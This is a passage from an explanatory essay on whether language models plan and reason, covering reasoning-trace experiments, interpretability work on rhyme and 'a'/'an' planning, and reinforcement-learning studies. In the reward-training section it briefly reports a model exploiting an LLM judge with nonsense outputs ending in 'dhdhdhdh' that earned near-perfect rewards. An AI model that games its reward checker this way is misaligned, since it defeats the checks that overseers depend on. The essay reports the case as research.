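They describe the Qwen3-8B results as largely consistent with the others, but the pattern is different. Swapped traces were slightly worse than no traces on both of these types of maze. On the mazes with long corridors, correct traces raised the score from 78.2% to 99.3%, and every correct answer came with a valid trace. The content of the trace mattered for this model, especially on unfamiliar mazes.

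Correct traces didn't help on every type of maze. On cave-like mazes with open chambers, Qwen3-8B scored 61.5% with no traces, 53.4% with correct ones and 38.1% with swapped ones. Valmeekam and colleagues add that the model might have practised mazes in its earlier training, so it may only have needed to learn the answer format. That could explain its high score without traces, but it doesn't explain why correct traces helped so much on the long corridors.

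Whether a trace's content matters also depends on where the answer appears. In the maze experiments, the network writes the path after the trace, so it can ignore the trace and still get the path right. In Countdown, the answer consists of steps within the search, as does the proof in Opedal and colleagues' task, so a model that wrote a trace for some other problem would fail. Good scores on these two tasks therefore require steps that fit the problem, but a model could still find some of those steps internally before writing them, as Qin and colleagues' model did when the traces left a step out.

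### Do these results apply to large models?

Most of these networks are tiny by current standards and learned a single task. Large models also write in ordinary language, where no program can replay every step, but researchers can edit a trace and see whether the answer changes. Hao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So*, inserted sentences into the traces of DeepSeek-R1 and two Qwen3 models, such as a resolution to leave Einstein out of a list of great scientists. The expected name appeared in more than 99% of answers before the edit and in 7% to 44% after it, depending on the model and the wording. The words in a trace can therefore strongly affect a large model's answer. But these lists were matters of opinion that required no search, and following an instruction is easier than drawing a valid conclusion.

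Other edits make little difference. Quanta Magazine describes a 2025 study by researchers at Northeastern University and the University of California, Berkeley, in which 30% to 60% of the steps in open models' traces had minimal effect on the answers to mathematics questions. A trace of several thousand tokens can evidently include many steps that the answer depends on, along with text that could be removed.

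All the researchers Quanta interviewed accepted that failures in small, open models may not carry over to the newest systems. Sébastien Bubeck of OpenAI went further and dismissed critical papers from the summer of 2025. He objected specifically to work from Apple, whose researchers had reported that reasoning models collapse on harder puzzles, and he attributed the collapse to a training quirk in models that are now obsolete. Even if he is right, we couldn't tell from better scores on hard puzzles whether the content of the traces produced them, since a network trained on swapped traces can also score 99.5%.

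Outsiders can't run these tests on the strongest models, because OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic don't publish their models' raw traces. In May 2026, an OpenAI model solved the unit distance problem, a famous open question in geometry. The company then released a summary of the model's trace that two experts had rewritten with another model's help. Mathematicians can follow the argument from such a summary, but to find out which parts of the trace the model needed, researchers would have to change the original text and run the model again.

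## Do language models trained on human text plan ahead internally?

Small networks trained only on answers can learn to look ahead through a graph without writing out intermediate steps, but their training repeated one kind of problem millions of times. A language model learns from ordinary text, which seldom isolates a planning problem. Researchers have therefore looked for places in text where a writer has to prepare for a word before reaching it. They have mostly used rhymes, because the end of a line restricts what can come before it, and words such as "a" and "an", which depend on the next word.

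### A rhyme chosen in advance

In 2025 Jack Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic gave Claude 3.5 Haiku the first line of a rhyming couplet, "He saw a carrot and had to grab it". The model continued, "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". To test whether it had planned the rhyme or improvised the line word by word and picked a rhyme only at the end, the researchers broke the model's activations down into features, patterns of activity that each tend to respond to one concept. Features for "rabbit" and "habit" were already active at the line break, before the model wrote any of the second line.

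The researchers then changed these features. When they suppressed "rabbit", the model wrote "His hunger was a powerful habit", so the comparison with a starving animal disappeared along with the last word. When they inserted features for "rabbit" or "green" into 25 other poems, the model ended its line with the inserted word 70% of the time. After a first line about moonlight, for example, it wrote "Upon the meadow's verdant green". But they found features for a planned word in only about half of the poems they examined, so either their method misses some of these features or the model doesn't always plan.

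The model is retargetable in a narrow sense, since the researchers changed only the last word and the model found new words to reach it. Its training text doesn't show whether a poet picked "rabbit" first and built the line around it or thought of it last. But if the poet did pick "rabbit" first, the earlier words depend on that choice, and a model that guesses the last word early can predict them better. Training on prediction can therefore reward a model for recovering part of a writing process that the text doesn't record.

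### When a future word counts as a plan

Most earlier studies only trained probes to predict future words from a model's activations. Hanna and Ameisen (2026), in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, argue that this is not enough to show planning. If a model could only write 0, 2, 4, 6 and so on, a probe could probably predict many of its future tokens, even though counting in twos takes no planning.

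Hanna and Ameisen repeated one of the probing experiments to show the problem. They gave models the first sentence of a children's story and asked for one more sentence introducing a new animal. A probe could often use the activations at the prompt's last token to predict which of the four most common animals would appear. With Llama-3-8B, it scored between 0.6 and 0.7 on a scale where 1 is perfect. They then replaced all the activations at that token with those from a prompt that had produced a different animal. The different animal appeared less than 10% of the time, and the original one usually still appeared.

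The models could still have worked out the original animal from the rest of the prompt, so this doesn't rule out an early choice. But the probe evidently hadn't found what determined the animal. The words before the animal didn't suggest any preparation either. One model wrote of "a small, curious fox", which could describe many other animals.

Hanna and Ameisen say that a model is planning only if one of its internal representations meets two conditions:

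- **Forward planning:** the representation causes the model to produce a particular word or concept later, beyond the next token.
- **Backward planning:** the same representation causes the model to write earlier words that make way for it.

A model reading "The capital of Texas" may already represent Austin, and that representation may cause it to write "Austin" two words later. This is only forward planning, because the next word would be "is" whatever the capital was. The rabbit couplet meets both conditions, because the planned rhyme also affects the words before it.

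### From "accountant" to "an"

Hanna and Ameisen tested five Qwen3 models, with 0.6 billion to 14 billion weights, on sentences such as "Someone who handles financial records is". The natural ending is "an accountant", so a model has to anticipate the noun to get the article right. In *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model*, one of the researchers behind the Claude study explains that anticipating later words helps a model predict the next one, using "an astronomer" as the example. In Hanna and Ameisen's test, 105 of the 458 nouns needed "an". A model that assigned "an" this probability in every sentence would have an average loss of 0.54 on the article, while one that had already identified the noun could bring the loss close to zero.

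In the 14-billion-weight model, the circuit works roughly as follows. By the last word of the prompt, "is", the description has activated features for "accountant". Those features activate others that make the model more likely to write "accountant", and these in turn activate features that promote "an". The article therefore depends on a noun the model hasn't written yet.

All five models were good at writing "a" where it was needed. The two smallest also wrote "a" wherever "an" was needed, while the largest got more than 80% of the "an" cases right and the other two fell in between. To test whether the noun features were responsible, the researchers switched them off in sentences the models had completed correctly, and "an" became less likely. In sentences the models had got wrong, they multiplied the features by five, and "an" became much more likely, even in the models with 4 and 8 billion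 weights. Boosting the same number of randomly chosen features didn't help. These changes had little effect on "a", presumably because it is the default and needs no preparation.

Hanna and Ameisen tested the simpler explanation that the "accountant" features promote "an" directly because the two often occur together. When they boosted these features while holding all the others fixed, most of the effect on "an" disappeared, so the influence must pass largely through the features that choose the article.

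They found a similar pattern with verbs. Given "There were 5 dogs but 4 left. Now there", a model should continue with "is 1". The smallest models could do the subtraction but didn't use that ability in time to choose the verb, so they wrote "there are 1 dog".

The ability doesn't extend to every similar task. In Spanish, where the article depends on the noun's gender, none of the models produced "la" in more than 60% of the cases that needed it, and few planning features were active. Hanna and Ameisen conclude that models learn separate mechanisms for separate tasks, starting with those that reduce the training loss most. We would expect this from a network with limited resources, and it is very different from a general ability to plan.

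### Couplets in open models

Choosing the right article ("a" or "an") requires planning only a short distance ahead. To test planning over longer distances, Hanna and Ameisen collected 985 first lines of couplets and had the Qwen3 models complete them. The 14-billion-parameter model rhymed about 60% of the time. Given the line "Fury burns where calm once stayed", it wrote "Hope flickers where the shadows laid".

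The model shows little sign of planning when it starts the second line. Near the end of that line, other features activate and direct the model's attention back to the end of the first line. The model then copies the sound it has to match, which leads it to "laid". This is closer to improvising than to what Claude did with "rabbit".

The researchers suppressed the rhyme features at the end of the first line and inserted those of a different rhyme. The larger models switched to the new rhyme about 40% of the time, so they met the first condition. To test the second condition, the researchers took the lines written under this intervention and removed the last word. If the model had prepared for the new rhyme, it should have been more likely to complete these lines with that rhyme than the original lines. But when the researchers steered the model towards the new rhyme again, it was about equally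 likely to produce that rhyme from either set of lines. The intervention had changed words in the middle of the line, but apparently not in a way that made the new rhyme easier to reach.

They suggest that training may put little pressure on models to prepare. During pretraining, a model always predicts the next word from the author's own earlier words. If it fails to prepare for "rabbit", the text supplies the right lead-up anyway. (The same feature of training let Bachmann and Nagarajan's networks ignore the goal in star-shaped graphs.)

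Maar, Paperno and colleagues (2026), in *What's the Plan?*, reached a more positive conclusion. They tested 23 open models with between 1 billion and 32 billion weights, from the Gemma, Qwen and Llama families. For each of ten rhymes they had 105 first lines, 85 of which they used to compute a steering vector,

$$s = 1.5\,(\bar{x}_{2} - \bar{x}_{1}),$$

where x̄₁ and x̄₂ are the average activations, at one token near the end of the first line, for lines with the old rhyme and the new one. Adding s at that token pushes the model towards the new rhyme. In one example, the first line ended in "wing", and Gemma 2 9B continued "Soaring above where true joy will sing". Steered towards words like "night", it wrote "Soaring above bathed in a golden light".

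Maar and colleagues tested backward planning by removing the first line of each couplet and the last word of the second, then asking the model to complete the remaining fragment. If the model had written the second line towards a rhyme, it should tend to produce that rhyme again. Every model produced the original rhyme more often from these fragments than from fragments of lines written for other rhymes. When a line had been written while the model was steered towards a new rhyme, its fragment also produced the new rhyme at close to the normal rate. They conclude that planning of this kind is universal, though weaker in smaller models.

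These results conflict less than they seem to. A model can pass Maar and colleagues' test by fitting only the few words just before the end of the line to the rhyme, since "bathed in a golden" makes "light" a likely next word whatever came earlier. Hanna and Ameisen also found features that prepare short phrases such as "in the night". Some of the effect Maar and colleagues found may come from subject matter, because a vector averaged from lines that end in "night" or "light" could carry ideas of darkness as well as a sound. Hanna and Ameisen found only some of the rhyme features, so their intervention may have left much of the original plan in place. Together, the studies suggest that models likely prepare a few words near the end of the line, but they give little evidence that models plan the whole line.

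Most of these models also seem to prepare for a sound rather than a particular word. When Maar and colleagues tried to make a line end in "night" instead of "light", or the reverse, they shifted the probability by at most 20% in Gemma 2 9B and 50% in Gemma 3 27B. They suspect that larger models more often choose a specific word in advance, as Claude did.

Their best evidence for a specific answer came from a verb test with Gemma 3 27B. Asked how many keys are left when 4 of 7 are lost, the model normally writes "are 3". When they steered it towards "1", it wrote "is" 93% of the time and "1" 58% of the time. When they supplied "is" without steering, it never answered "1", so the steering had changed the planned number as well as the verb. But this was their clearest example, and across all the questions with the answer 3, the number changed only 9% of the time.

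### Where the model keeps the rhyme

Steering a model at the last word of the first line changes the word that the second line has to rhyme with. This should change the rhyme in any model that can rhyme, even one that only looks back at that word when it has to produce the rhyme. The line break is a better place to test for planning because it has no sound of its own. If changing the activations there changes the rhyme, the model must have stored something about the rhyme before starting the second line.

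In *Where's the Plan?*, Ma and Rui (2026) compared the two places in 14 models with up to 70 billion weights. They ran each model on pairs of first lines with different last words, such as "fright" and "fear", and copied activations from one run into the other. In one successful case, the first line still ended in "fright", but the second became "and hoped that someone would appear". The table shows how often the rhyme switched when they copied every layer's activations at one of the two places.

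| Model | Last word of first line | Line break |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 76% | 1% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 75% | 2% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 90% | 0% |
| Gemma-3-27B | 85% | 67% |

In the other ten models, the rate at the line break was never above 7%. Only Gemma-3-27B's rhymes depended on information stored there. Around this model's thirtieth layer, the information that determines the rhyme moves from the last word to the line break, mostly through five attention heads. Maar and colleagues also found that steering at the line break worked well only in this model and in Gemma 2 9B, which Ma and Rui did not test. Ma and Rui used only five pairs of prompts, so the exact rates are uncertain, but the difference between 67% and 7% is too large to be sampling error.

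Probe results were misleading here. In the largest Qwen and Llama models, probes could detect information about the coming rhyme at the line break, but changing the activations there had almost no effect. In ordinary text, probes predicted a token eight places ahead no better than guessing from word frequency alone. Size doesn't explain the difference between the models, since the Llama model is more than twice as large as Gemma-3-27B. Ma and Rui measured only the final rhyme, so their results concern forward planning and don't show whether Gemma prepares the words in between.

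### Planning and improvising in the same model

Nainani, Watts and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models*, set a stricter test. They count a feature as part of a plan if it promotes a specific later token and if suppressing it early has three effects: the next token changes, something in between changes, and the later token disappears. If the feature matters only immediately before the later token, they call this improvisation.

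They gave the carrot couplet to Gemma-2-2B, which answered "A tasty treat, a crunchy habit". The features for "habit" had an effect only at the last step, so the model had improvised the rhyme. This result is compatible with Maar and colleagues' claim that planning is universal, because a model that stores only the rhyme's sound could pass their test but fail this one.

Nainani and colleagues then studied 60 short Python problems that the model could solve. They found planning in 13 and improvisation in 11, and couldn't classify the other 36 as either. Suppressing a feature sometimes produced nonsense, possibly because the intervention had broken the model rather than removed a plan.

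In one of the 13, the program had to sort pairs by their second item. Python counts from zero, so the code needs a "1" near the end to pick out that item. Features for this "1" were active when the model was about to write a comma after the name of the list. When the researchers suppressed these features, the model closed the bracket without writing the sorting rule, and the program failed its tests. This is a good example of backward planning because the comma was useful only if something followed it.

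The evidence is less convincing for another task, computing the *n*-th tetrahedral number, n(n+1)(n+2)/6. Nainani and colleagues trace the plan for the "2" in this formula to a feature in the network's first layer, at the word "find" near the start of the prompt. If the prompt asked the model to find the *n*-th tetrahedral number, the network had no information at that word about which formula it would need. Suppressing the feature did make the model switch to a wrong method, but a feature can affect later text without being a plan for it.

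### Models with only pretraining

Claude 3.5 Haiku and the Qwen3 models in Hanna and Ameisen's main experiments had further training after pretraining, so their planning could have come from that later training rather than from predicting text. For comparison, Hanna and Ameisen, Maar and colleagues, and Nainani and colleagues also tested base models, which have had only pretraining.

Base versions of Qwen3 were slightly better than the further-trained versions at choosing "an" but much worse at choosing "is", even though they could do the subtraction. Hanna and Ameisen attribute these differences to the training data, since articles are very common in ordinary text, while later training emphasizes mathematics more. Maar and colleagues tested base versions of all their models except Qwen3-32B. These generally rhymed less reliably than the further-trained versions, but all showed some backward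 planning on the completion test.

The base version of Gemma-2-2B solved all 11 coding problems on which the further-trained version had improvised, but only 7 of the 13 on which the further-trained version had planned. The problems in the second group may have been harder. However, when Nainani and colleagues examined the base model's internals, they found that it often planned, but for the wrong token. When asked to form the largest number from a list of digits, it prepared to call Python's "max" function, while the further-trained version prepared to sort the digits.

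Pretraining is therefore enough for a model to learn to prepare a few words ahead. Later training seems to improve its choice of what to prepare for, at least in this small model.

### From holding a word in view to comparing alternatives

Planning for "rabbit" is easier than solving the four-number puzzle, because the first line nearly determines the sound of the last word and a model has seen many phrases that lead to any common rhyme. If a model were searching, an experimenter should be able to make it choose a different candidate by changing how it judges one of them. Cruz did something close to this with a chess network by disturbing a later move in one line of play, which often made the network favour a different line.

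Among the language models, Claude comes closest to planning ahead, because "rabbit" and "habit" were active together and suppressing one led the model to use the other. But the model may just use the word with the stronger feature, without checking whether a sensible line can end in it. Researchers could test this by making it hard to end the line with "rabbit", for example by requiring words that don't fit with it, and seeing whether the "rabbit" features fade before the model starts the line.

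The base version of Gemma-2-2B also had competing plans on the tetrahedral problem. Features for the correct "2" were active alongside features for a minus sign from a wrong formula. The model wrote the minus sign. When Nainani and colleagues suppressed the minus-sign features, it wrote "2" instead. Both alternatives were clearly present, but nothing in the model had rejected the wrong one.

Ustaomeroglu, Askin and colleagues (2025), in *Internal Planning in Language Models*, looked for alternatives more systematically, in an artificial grammar, path-finding problems and ordinary text. They compressed groups of activations into a small set of codes and measured the mutual information between them,

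$$I(A;B) = \sum_{a,b} p(a,b)\,\log\frac{p(a,b)}{p(a)\,p(b)},$$

which is zero when knowing one code says nothing about the other and grows as they become more closely linked. They found that models retain information about correct continuations they don't write, to a degree that depends on the task and the quality of the model. This is what a process that compares alternatives would need. But the information could be there simply because the problem itself determines which continuations are correct, and Ustaomeroglu and colleagues did not change it to see whether the model's choice changed. They say themselves that mutual information is not a direct measure of planning.

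None of these studies shows a language model judging alternatives against a goal before it writes. In the four-number puzzle, evidence of this might be that features for several possible first results, such as 15 and 56, are active at the end of the prompt, and that the model chooses 56 because the target is 50. If researchers then changed the target to 24 by replacing only the activations that represent it, the model should prefer a first move that leads to 24, such as 8−2. If they suppressed that move, the model should switch to another that also works, not just to the next most common first move.

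## Does training on success and failure add what imitation leaves out?

Pretraining penalizes a mistake like Gemma-2-2B's wrong minus sign only if the training text contains the formula. Running the code would expose the error, and reinforcement learning could use the result to change the network. Some researchers think this feedback is the main thing imitation lacks, while others think it mostly brings out abilities the model has already learned through imitation.

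### The argument from experience

Richard Sutton, one of the founders of reinforcement learning, told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in *Richard Sutton*, an interview from September 2025, that language models are about "mimicking people" and not about figuring out what to do. He said they can predict what a person would say, but they "don't have the ability to predict what will happen." Someone who expects a cup to tip over soon sees whether it does. In Sutton's view, a language model never gets a similar check on what it says, because its training doesn't define a right thing to say.

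Patel suggested that predicting the next token is itself a goal. Sutton disagreed because predicting tokens "doesn't change the world", since they arrive whatever the model predicts. Patel also argued that imitation supplies a prior, meaning reasonable first guesses. A model with good guesses gets some answers right, and training on success can build on those. Sutton replied that a prior has to be a belief about what is true, and that language models have no truth for such a belief to be about.

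This is a fair description of pretraining, but it doesn't address Patel's point about the training that follows. Once developers add a program that checks answers, there is a right answer, and pretraining has already made some guesses more likely than others. Sutton accepted part of this for mathematics, where a model can have the goal of finding a proof. He thinks the physical world is different because a learner there has to discover the consequences of its actions.

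David Silver, who led the work on the Go program AlphaGo, and Richard Sutton think imitation can reach a competent human level in many areas but probably can't go far beyond it, since new theorems and technologies are by definition missing from human data (*Welcome to the Era of Experience*, 2025). An imitator may also inherit mistaken ways of thinking. An agent trained on human reasoning from 5,000 years ago might explain a physical event by spirits. People got past such explanations by running experiments rather than by studying earlier explanations.

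Silver and Sutton see the same limit in rewards based on human ratings, because an agent can't discover a strategy that its raters undervalue. They prefer "grounded" rewards, which measure an action's results, such as a student's exam scores or the strength of a new material. Their main example is AlphaProof, Google DeepMind's theorem-proving program. It started with around 100,000 formal proofs written by people, then generated about 100 million more by trying proofs and having a formal system check them.

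The AI researcher Andrej Karpathy thinks this kind of start is necessary. In *Animals vs Ghosts* (2025), he points out that a newborn zebra can run after its mother within minutes. It couldn't do this if it had to start by twitching its muscles at random, so evolution must have supplied most of the ability. Developers can't rerun evolution, but they can pretrain models on text from the internet, which Karpathy calls "our crappy evolution". In a later interview, Patel's *Andrej Karpathy*, he described an early OpenAI project that tried to train agents to operate web pages with a keyboard and mouse. Random typing almost never earned a reward, so the agents had almost nothing to learn from. Developers now build such agents on top of language models.

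Sutton's side can point to AlphaZero, which learned Go without seeing any human games and still beat AlphaGo, which had first learned from them. Karpathy replies that Go is a simple, closed world, "essentially a harder version of tic tac toe". Silver is now testing the idea on a larger scale. According to Sovereign AI (2026), a British government investor, he founded Ineffable Intelligence to build systems that learn beyond the limits of human data. *Partnering with Ineffable Intelligence*, by Sequoia Capital, another investor, says the company will use no pretraining. If its agents learn to reason about open problems, that will show that human text is a convenient starting point but not a necessary one.

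### How a checked answer changes a model

DeepSeek-R1-Zero is the best-known early example of large-scale reward training. DeepSeek took a pretrained model, gave it problems in mathematics and programming, and asked it to write its reasoning between two markers and then its answer. Simple programs gave one reward for a correct answer and another for using this format. DeepSeek reported in January 2025 that it used no human solutions at this stage.

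For each problem, the model writes a group of attempts, and training compares them with one another. With sixteen attempts and rewards r₁ to r₁₆, the score for attempt i is

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \operatorname{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_{16})}{\operatorname{std}(r_1,\dots,r_{16})}.$$

Training then makes every token of an attempt more likely if the attempt's score is positive and less likely if it is negative, but limits how far the probabilities can move at once. If three of sixteen attempts at the four-number puzzle earn a reward of 1 and the rest earn 0, each success scores +2.08 and each failure −0.48.

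A detour through 8+7 in a successful attempt also gets +2.08. Karpathy described this to Patel as "sucking supervision through a straw", because training applies the single number from a long attempt to everything in it.

But the noise partly cancels over many attempts. Suppose ten of the sixteen attempts start with 8+7 and one of them succeeds, while six start with 7×8 and two succeed. The average score is −0.22 for the attempts starting with 8+7 and +0.37 for those starting with 7×8, so training shifts the model towards the better first move. The reward therefore provides information about unfinished positions, even though it depends only on the final result. Published solutions rarely allow this comparison between first moves.

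If all sixteen attempts at a problem fail, every score is zero and the model learns nothing from it. A model that succeeds once in a hundred attempts will have at least one success in about 15% of its groups of sixteen, while one that succeeds once in a million will have a success in about one group out of 62,500. This is Karpathy's cold start problem, and it is why the quality of the pretrained model matters so much. DeepSeek's pretrained model already solved 15.6% of the problems in the 2024 AIME, an American high-school math competition, on its first attempt. Reward training raised this to 71.0%, and the traces grew from hundreds of tokens to thousands.

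The method also needs a way to check solutions that the model can't exploit. Karpathy described a case in which another language model judged the solutions. The rewards suddenly became nearly perfect, but the solutions had turned into nonsense ending in "dhdhdhdh", which the judge rated as correct. DeepSeek checked solutions with fixed rules partly to avoid this problem.

### Does the reward create reasoning or select it?

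DeepSeek wrote that instead of teaching the model how to solve problems, "we simply provide it with the right incentives". This doesn't show whether the model could already reason before it was trained with rewards. In March 2025, Zichen Liu and colleagues reported that DeepSeek's pretrained model sometimes wrote passages of self-correction before any such training, including the kind DeepSeek had called an "aha moment".

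Yang Yue and colleagues tested the question in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs Beyond the Base Model?* (2025). They gave models many attempts at each problem, before and after reward training, and counted a problem as solved if any attempt was right. If a model solves a problem with probability p on each attempt, its chance of solving it at least once in k attempts is

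$$\text{pass@}k = 1-(1-p)^k.$$

The reward-trained models did better with one attempt, but the pretrained models usually overtook them when both had hundreds of attempts. In one comparison of models with 32 billion weights, the pretrained version solved about 9% more of the problems with 128 attempts each.

A made-up case shows how this can happen. A pretrained model solves each of ten problems on 5% of its attempts. Reward training raises its success rate to 90% on six of them and lowers it to zero on the other four. Its first-attempt score rises from 5% to 54%, but the pretrained model solves more problems once each model gets 18 attempts at each. With 100 attempts, the pretrained model solves nearly all ten, while the trained one still solves six. Yue and colleagues concluded that reward training makes a model's existing solutions more likely and can make it lose rare ones. Training on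 a stronger model's traces, by contrast, let models solve new problems.

Counting any correct answer can credit lucky guesses, because AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999. A thousand random guesses would include the right one 63% of the time. Yue and colleagues read the reasoning behind some of the pretrained models' correct answers to hard problems and found at least one sound solution for most of those problems. But when Xumeng Wen and colleagues also required another model to judge the reasoning correct, the reward-trained model kept its lead even over many attempts.

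Experiments with uninformative rewards provide a second piece of evidence for selection. In 2025 Rulin Shao and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with random rewards, and its score on a set of competition problems still rose by 21 percentage points, compared with 29 for correct rewards. Models from other families gained little or nothing from random rewards. The Qwen model already tended to work through problems in computer code, which improved its results, and the reward training made it do so more often. It may also have seen some of the test problems before. A large gain after reward training therefore doesn't by itself show that the model learned from success and failure.

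Kanishk Gandhi, who led the Stream of Search experiments, asked which habits a model needs before reward training can work. In *Cognitive Behaviors that Enable Self-Improving Reasoners* (2025), Gandhi and colleagues gave Qwen and Llama models, each with 3 billion weights, the same reward training on Countdown, the four-number puzzle with varying targets. Qwen's accuracy rose to about 60% and Llama's to about 30%. Qwen already tended to check its results and go back after a failure, while Llama seldom did. After a short round of imitation on traces that showed these habits, Llama improved as much as Qwen did under reward training.

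The traces worked about as well when their solutions were wrong, as long as they contained checking and backtracking. Filler text of the same length didn't help. The researchers also gave Llama these habits by further pretraining it on mathematical web pages, which they had selected and rewritten to show the habits more often. So text can teach a model how to search for a solution, but ordinary text may show these habits too rarely for the model to learn them, and reward training then has nothing to strengthen.

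Constantin Venhoff and colleagues make the most direct case for selection in *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When* (2025). They looked for patterns of activity linked to steps such as checking a result or trying another approach, then added the corresponding patterns to a pretrained model's activations while it worked. This closed up to 91% of the performance gap between the pretrained model and one trained to write long reasoning traces. They changed the activations at only about 12% of the tokens and did not change the weights.

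However, the model with the extra training supplied the timing, which is a large part of search. A model that can go back to an earlier position but doesn't do so when it reaches 47 isn't searching for 50. Similarly, in Yue and colleagues' test, the pretrained model needs something outside itself to pick the one right attempt out of hundreds. If reward training teaches the model to make that choice itself, it adds part of search, even if the model is only selecting among steps it could already produce.

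### New rules and new combinations

Changing the task is one way to tell learning from sharpening. Tianzhe Chu and colleagues did this in *SFT Memorizes, RL Generalizes* (2025) with a card version of the Game of 24. The jack, queen and king all counted as 10 in training, but as 11, 12 and 13 in the test. Before further training, the model scored 11.5% under the new rule. Supervised fine-tuning lowered that score to 3.4%, while reinforcement learning raised it to 15.0%. They also trained the model on a street-navigation task with compass directions and tested it with "left" and "right". Its starting score was 80.8%, which fell to 1.3% with fine-tuning and rose to 91.8% with reinforcement learning.

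The fine-tuned model had evidently tied its answers to the rule in its training examples. But 15.0% is a poor score at the card game, and the comparison put imitation at a disadvantage because the instructions never varied in training. Xiaofeng Lin and colleagues reported later in 2025 that fine-tuning generalized about as well as reinforcement learning once the training examples had varied instructions and included the reasoning steps. Chu and colleagues also had to do some fine-tuning before reinforcement learning, because their model otherwise ignored the required format and earned almost no rewards.

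Lifan Yuan and colleagues found better evidence that reward training can teach something new in *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))* (2025). They invented operations on strings of letters, gave them meaningless names and taught a model each one separately. Then they rewarded the model for correctly applying one operation to the result of another. It learned to do this for pairs of operations it had never seen together, and for longer chains than any in its reward training. Fine-tuning on correct examples of the same problems didn't have this effect. The skill carried over to Countdown if the model already knew the basic arithmetic.

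Since the operations were invented, these combinations can't have appeared in the model's pretraining data. The general idea of applying one rule after another could have, since it is common in mathematics and code, so this isn't reasoning from nothing. NVIDIA researchers reported a similar result in 2025 with a model of 1.5 billion weights. After unusually long reward training on varied tasks, it solved some kinds of puzzle that the starting model failed no matter how many attempts it had. Yue and colleagues' finding therefore seems to reflect the fairly short training on familiar mathematics and code that was common in early 2025, not a limit on reward training in general.

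### Search learned from the final reward alone

Yang, Huang and colleagues (2026) proved in *Agentic Transformers Provably Learn to Search via Reinforcement Learning* that a small transformer with no prior training can learn depth-first search from reward, without any demonstrations.

The network moves through a hidden tree in which every junction has k branches. Its input at each step is the name of its current position and whether that position is a junction, a dead end or the goal. It can go down any branch or back up. The episode ends if it repeats a choice at the same position or tries an impossible move. It gets a reward only when it reaches the goal.

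The finished network uses two attention heads. One finds the branches the network has already tried from its current position and makes them less likely. The other uses the labels to make moving up more likely at a dead end and less likely at a junction. When the network has tried every branch at a junction, the first head suppresses them all so strongly that moving up becomes the most likely move.

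In the first stage of training, on trees one level deep, the network learns to leave dead ends and avoid repeats. It still does badly on deeper trees, because it searches one branch completely and then fails to climb out of it. On two-level trees with three branches per junction, it succeeds about a third of the time. In the second stage, it trains on two-level trees and learns to climb out. The proof guarantees that it then succeeds on deeper trees, up to a maximum depth the experimenter sets, with a probability as close to 1 as desired.

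The first stage works because the problem is easy enough to solve by luck. With three branches, an untrained network chooses among four moves at random and reaches the goal of a one-level tree about 28% of the time. In a tree ten levels deep, the chance of walking straight to the goal is less than one in a million. The easy trees give this network a starting ability, as pretraining does for a language model. *Outcome-based RL provably leads transformers to reason, but only with the right data*, a 2026 paper by other theorists, reaches a related conclusion.

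The result depends heavily on its assumptions. Yang and colleagues restricted one head to comparing positions and the other to comparing labels, so the network didn't have to learn which information mattered. They gave every position, move and label a code that didn't overlap with any other, started all the weights at zero, and froze most of them for the second stage. The proof also assumes that every branch is equally likely to lead to the goal. The rules of the game leave little alternative to depth-first search. A network that leaves a junction early can't come back, so it is guaranteed to reach the goal only if it finishes each branch first.

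Even so, the network learned to backtrack without being shown how, because backtracking led to the goal. This is a counterexample to the idea that reward can only select among behaviours a model has copied from people. The learning was slow, since the second stage of the researchers' simulation used 49,600 updates with 256 episodes each, or about 12.7 million attempts at trees with nine endpoints. The learned search also cannot judge which unfinished branch looks promising. But when the goal was more likely to be down some branches than others, networks that got a smaller reward for a longer route did learn to try the likely branches first.

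### Better play without clearer concepts

Nagar and Tan (2026), in *Reasoning or Pattern Exploitation?*, looked inside small language models before, during and after reward training on tic-tac-toe. The game has only 5,478 legal positions, so they could compute the best moves in all of them. They trained three models with 0.5 to 1.5 billion weights, rewarding them for making legal moves and using the required format, and in the harder task also for choosing a best move. After training, the models chose a best move between 27% and 76% of the time, depending on the model and the setting. Untrained models made to use the same format chose one between 0.4% and 8% of the time.

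That gain overstates how much strategy the models learned. On boards with at least five legal moves, picking legal moves at random would find a best move 39.2% of the time, so much of the improvement probably came from making legal moves. The best model, Qwen2.5-1.5B, scored 63.6% on such boards, clearly better than chance. But when Nagar and Tan showed boards as a grid of characters instead of in words, its overall accuracy fell from 73% to 44%. On rotated or reflected versions of the same board, it chose the corresponding move only 57% of the time.

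Training mainly changed how this model internally arranged information that was already in the prompt. Early, middle and late positions became much easier to tell apart, but strategic situations, such as having to block the opponent, formed no clear groups. Probes could identify whose turn it was perfectly both before and after training. Their scores for strategy and symmetry were between 0.68 and 0.86, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, and training changed these scores by no more than 0.005.

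Nagar and Tan conclude that the models learned to rely more on cues in the prompt and didn't form new abstractions. The probe results support the claim about abstractions, but a score near 0.86 means that much of the information was there from the start, and the models could have learned to use it better without making it easier to read. When the researchers copied activations from one board to another at a late layer, the model switched to the other board's best move in 66 of 100 pairs, compared with 12 for an unrelated board. The same change in the middle layers had no effect, so the model apparently didn't use the arrangement they had measured there to choose its move.

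Nagar and Tan also measured the models' activations at the end of the prompt, before the models had written any reasoning. They acknowledge that this test would have missed the effect if reward training had taught a model to work through threats in its written trace. The study also can't show whether imitation would have done worse, because the fine-tuned models just repeated their prompts. Models this small may also differ from large ones in the respect being studied. The study does show that a model's score can rise a lot with almost no change in the concepts a probe can find, as Venhoff and colleagues' account would predict.

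### What discoveries show

A model that finds something nobody knew can't have copied it. By July 2026, people working with Anthropic's model Fable had a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture, a problem in algebra that dates from 1939. The conjecture is about maps that move points by polynomial formulas. The Jacobian determinant of such a map measures how much it stretches small regions. The conjecture was that if this determinant is a nonzero constant, another polynomial map undoes the first. For example, the map that sends (x, y) to (x + y², y) has a determinant of 1 everywhere, and subtracting y² from the first coordinate undoes it.

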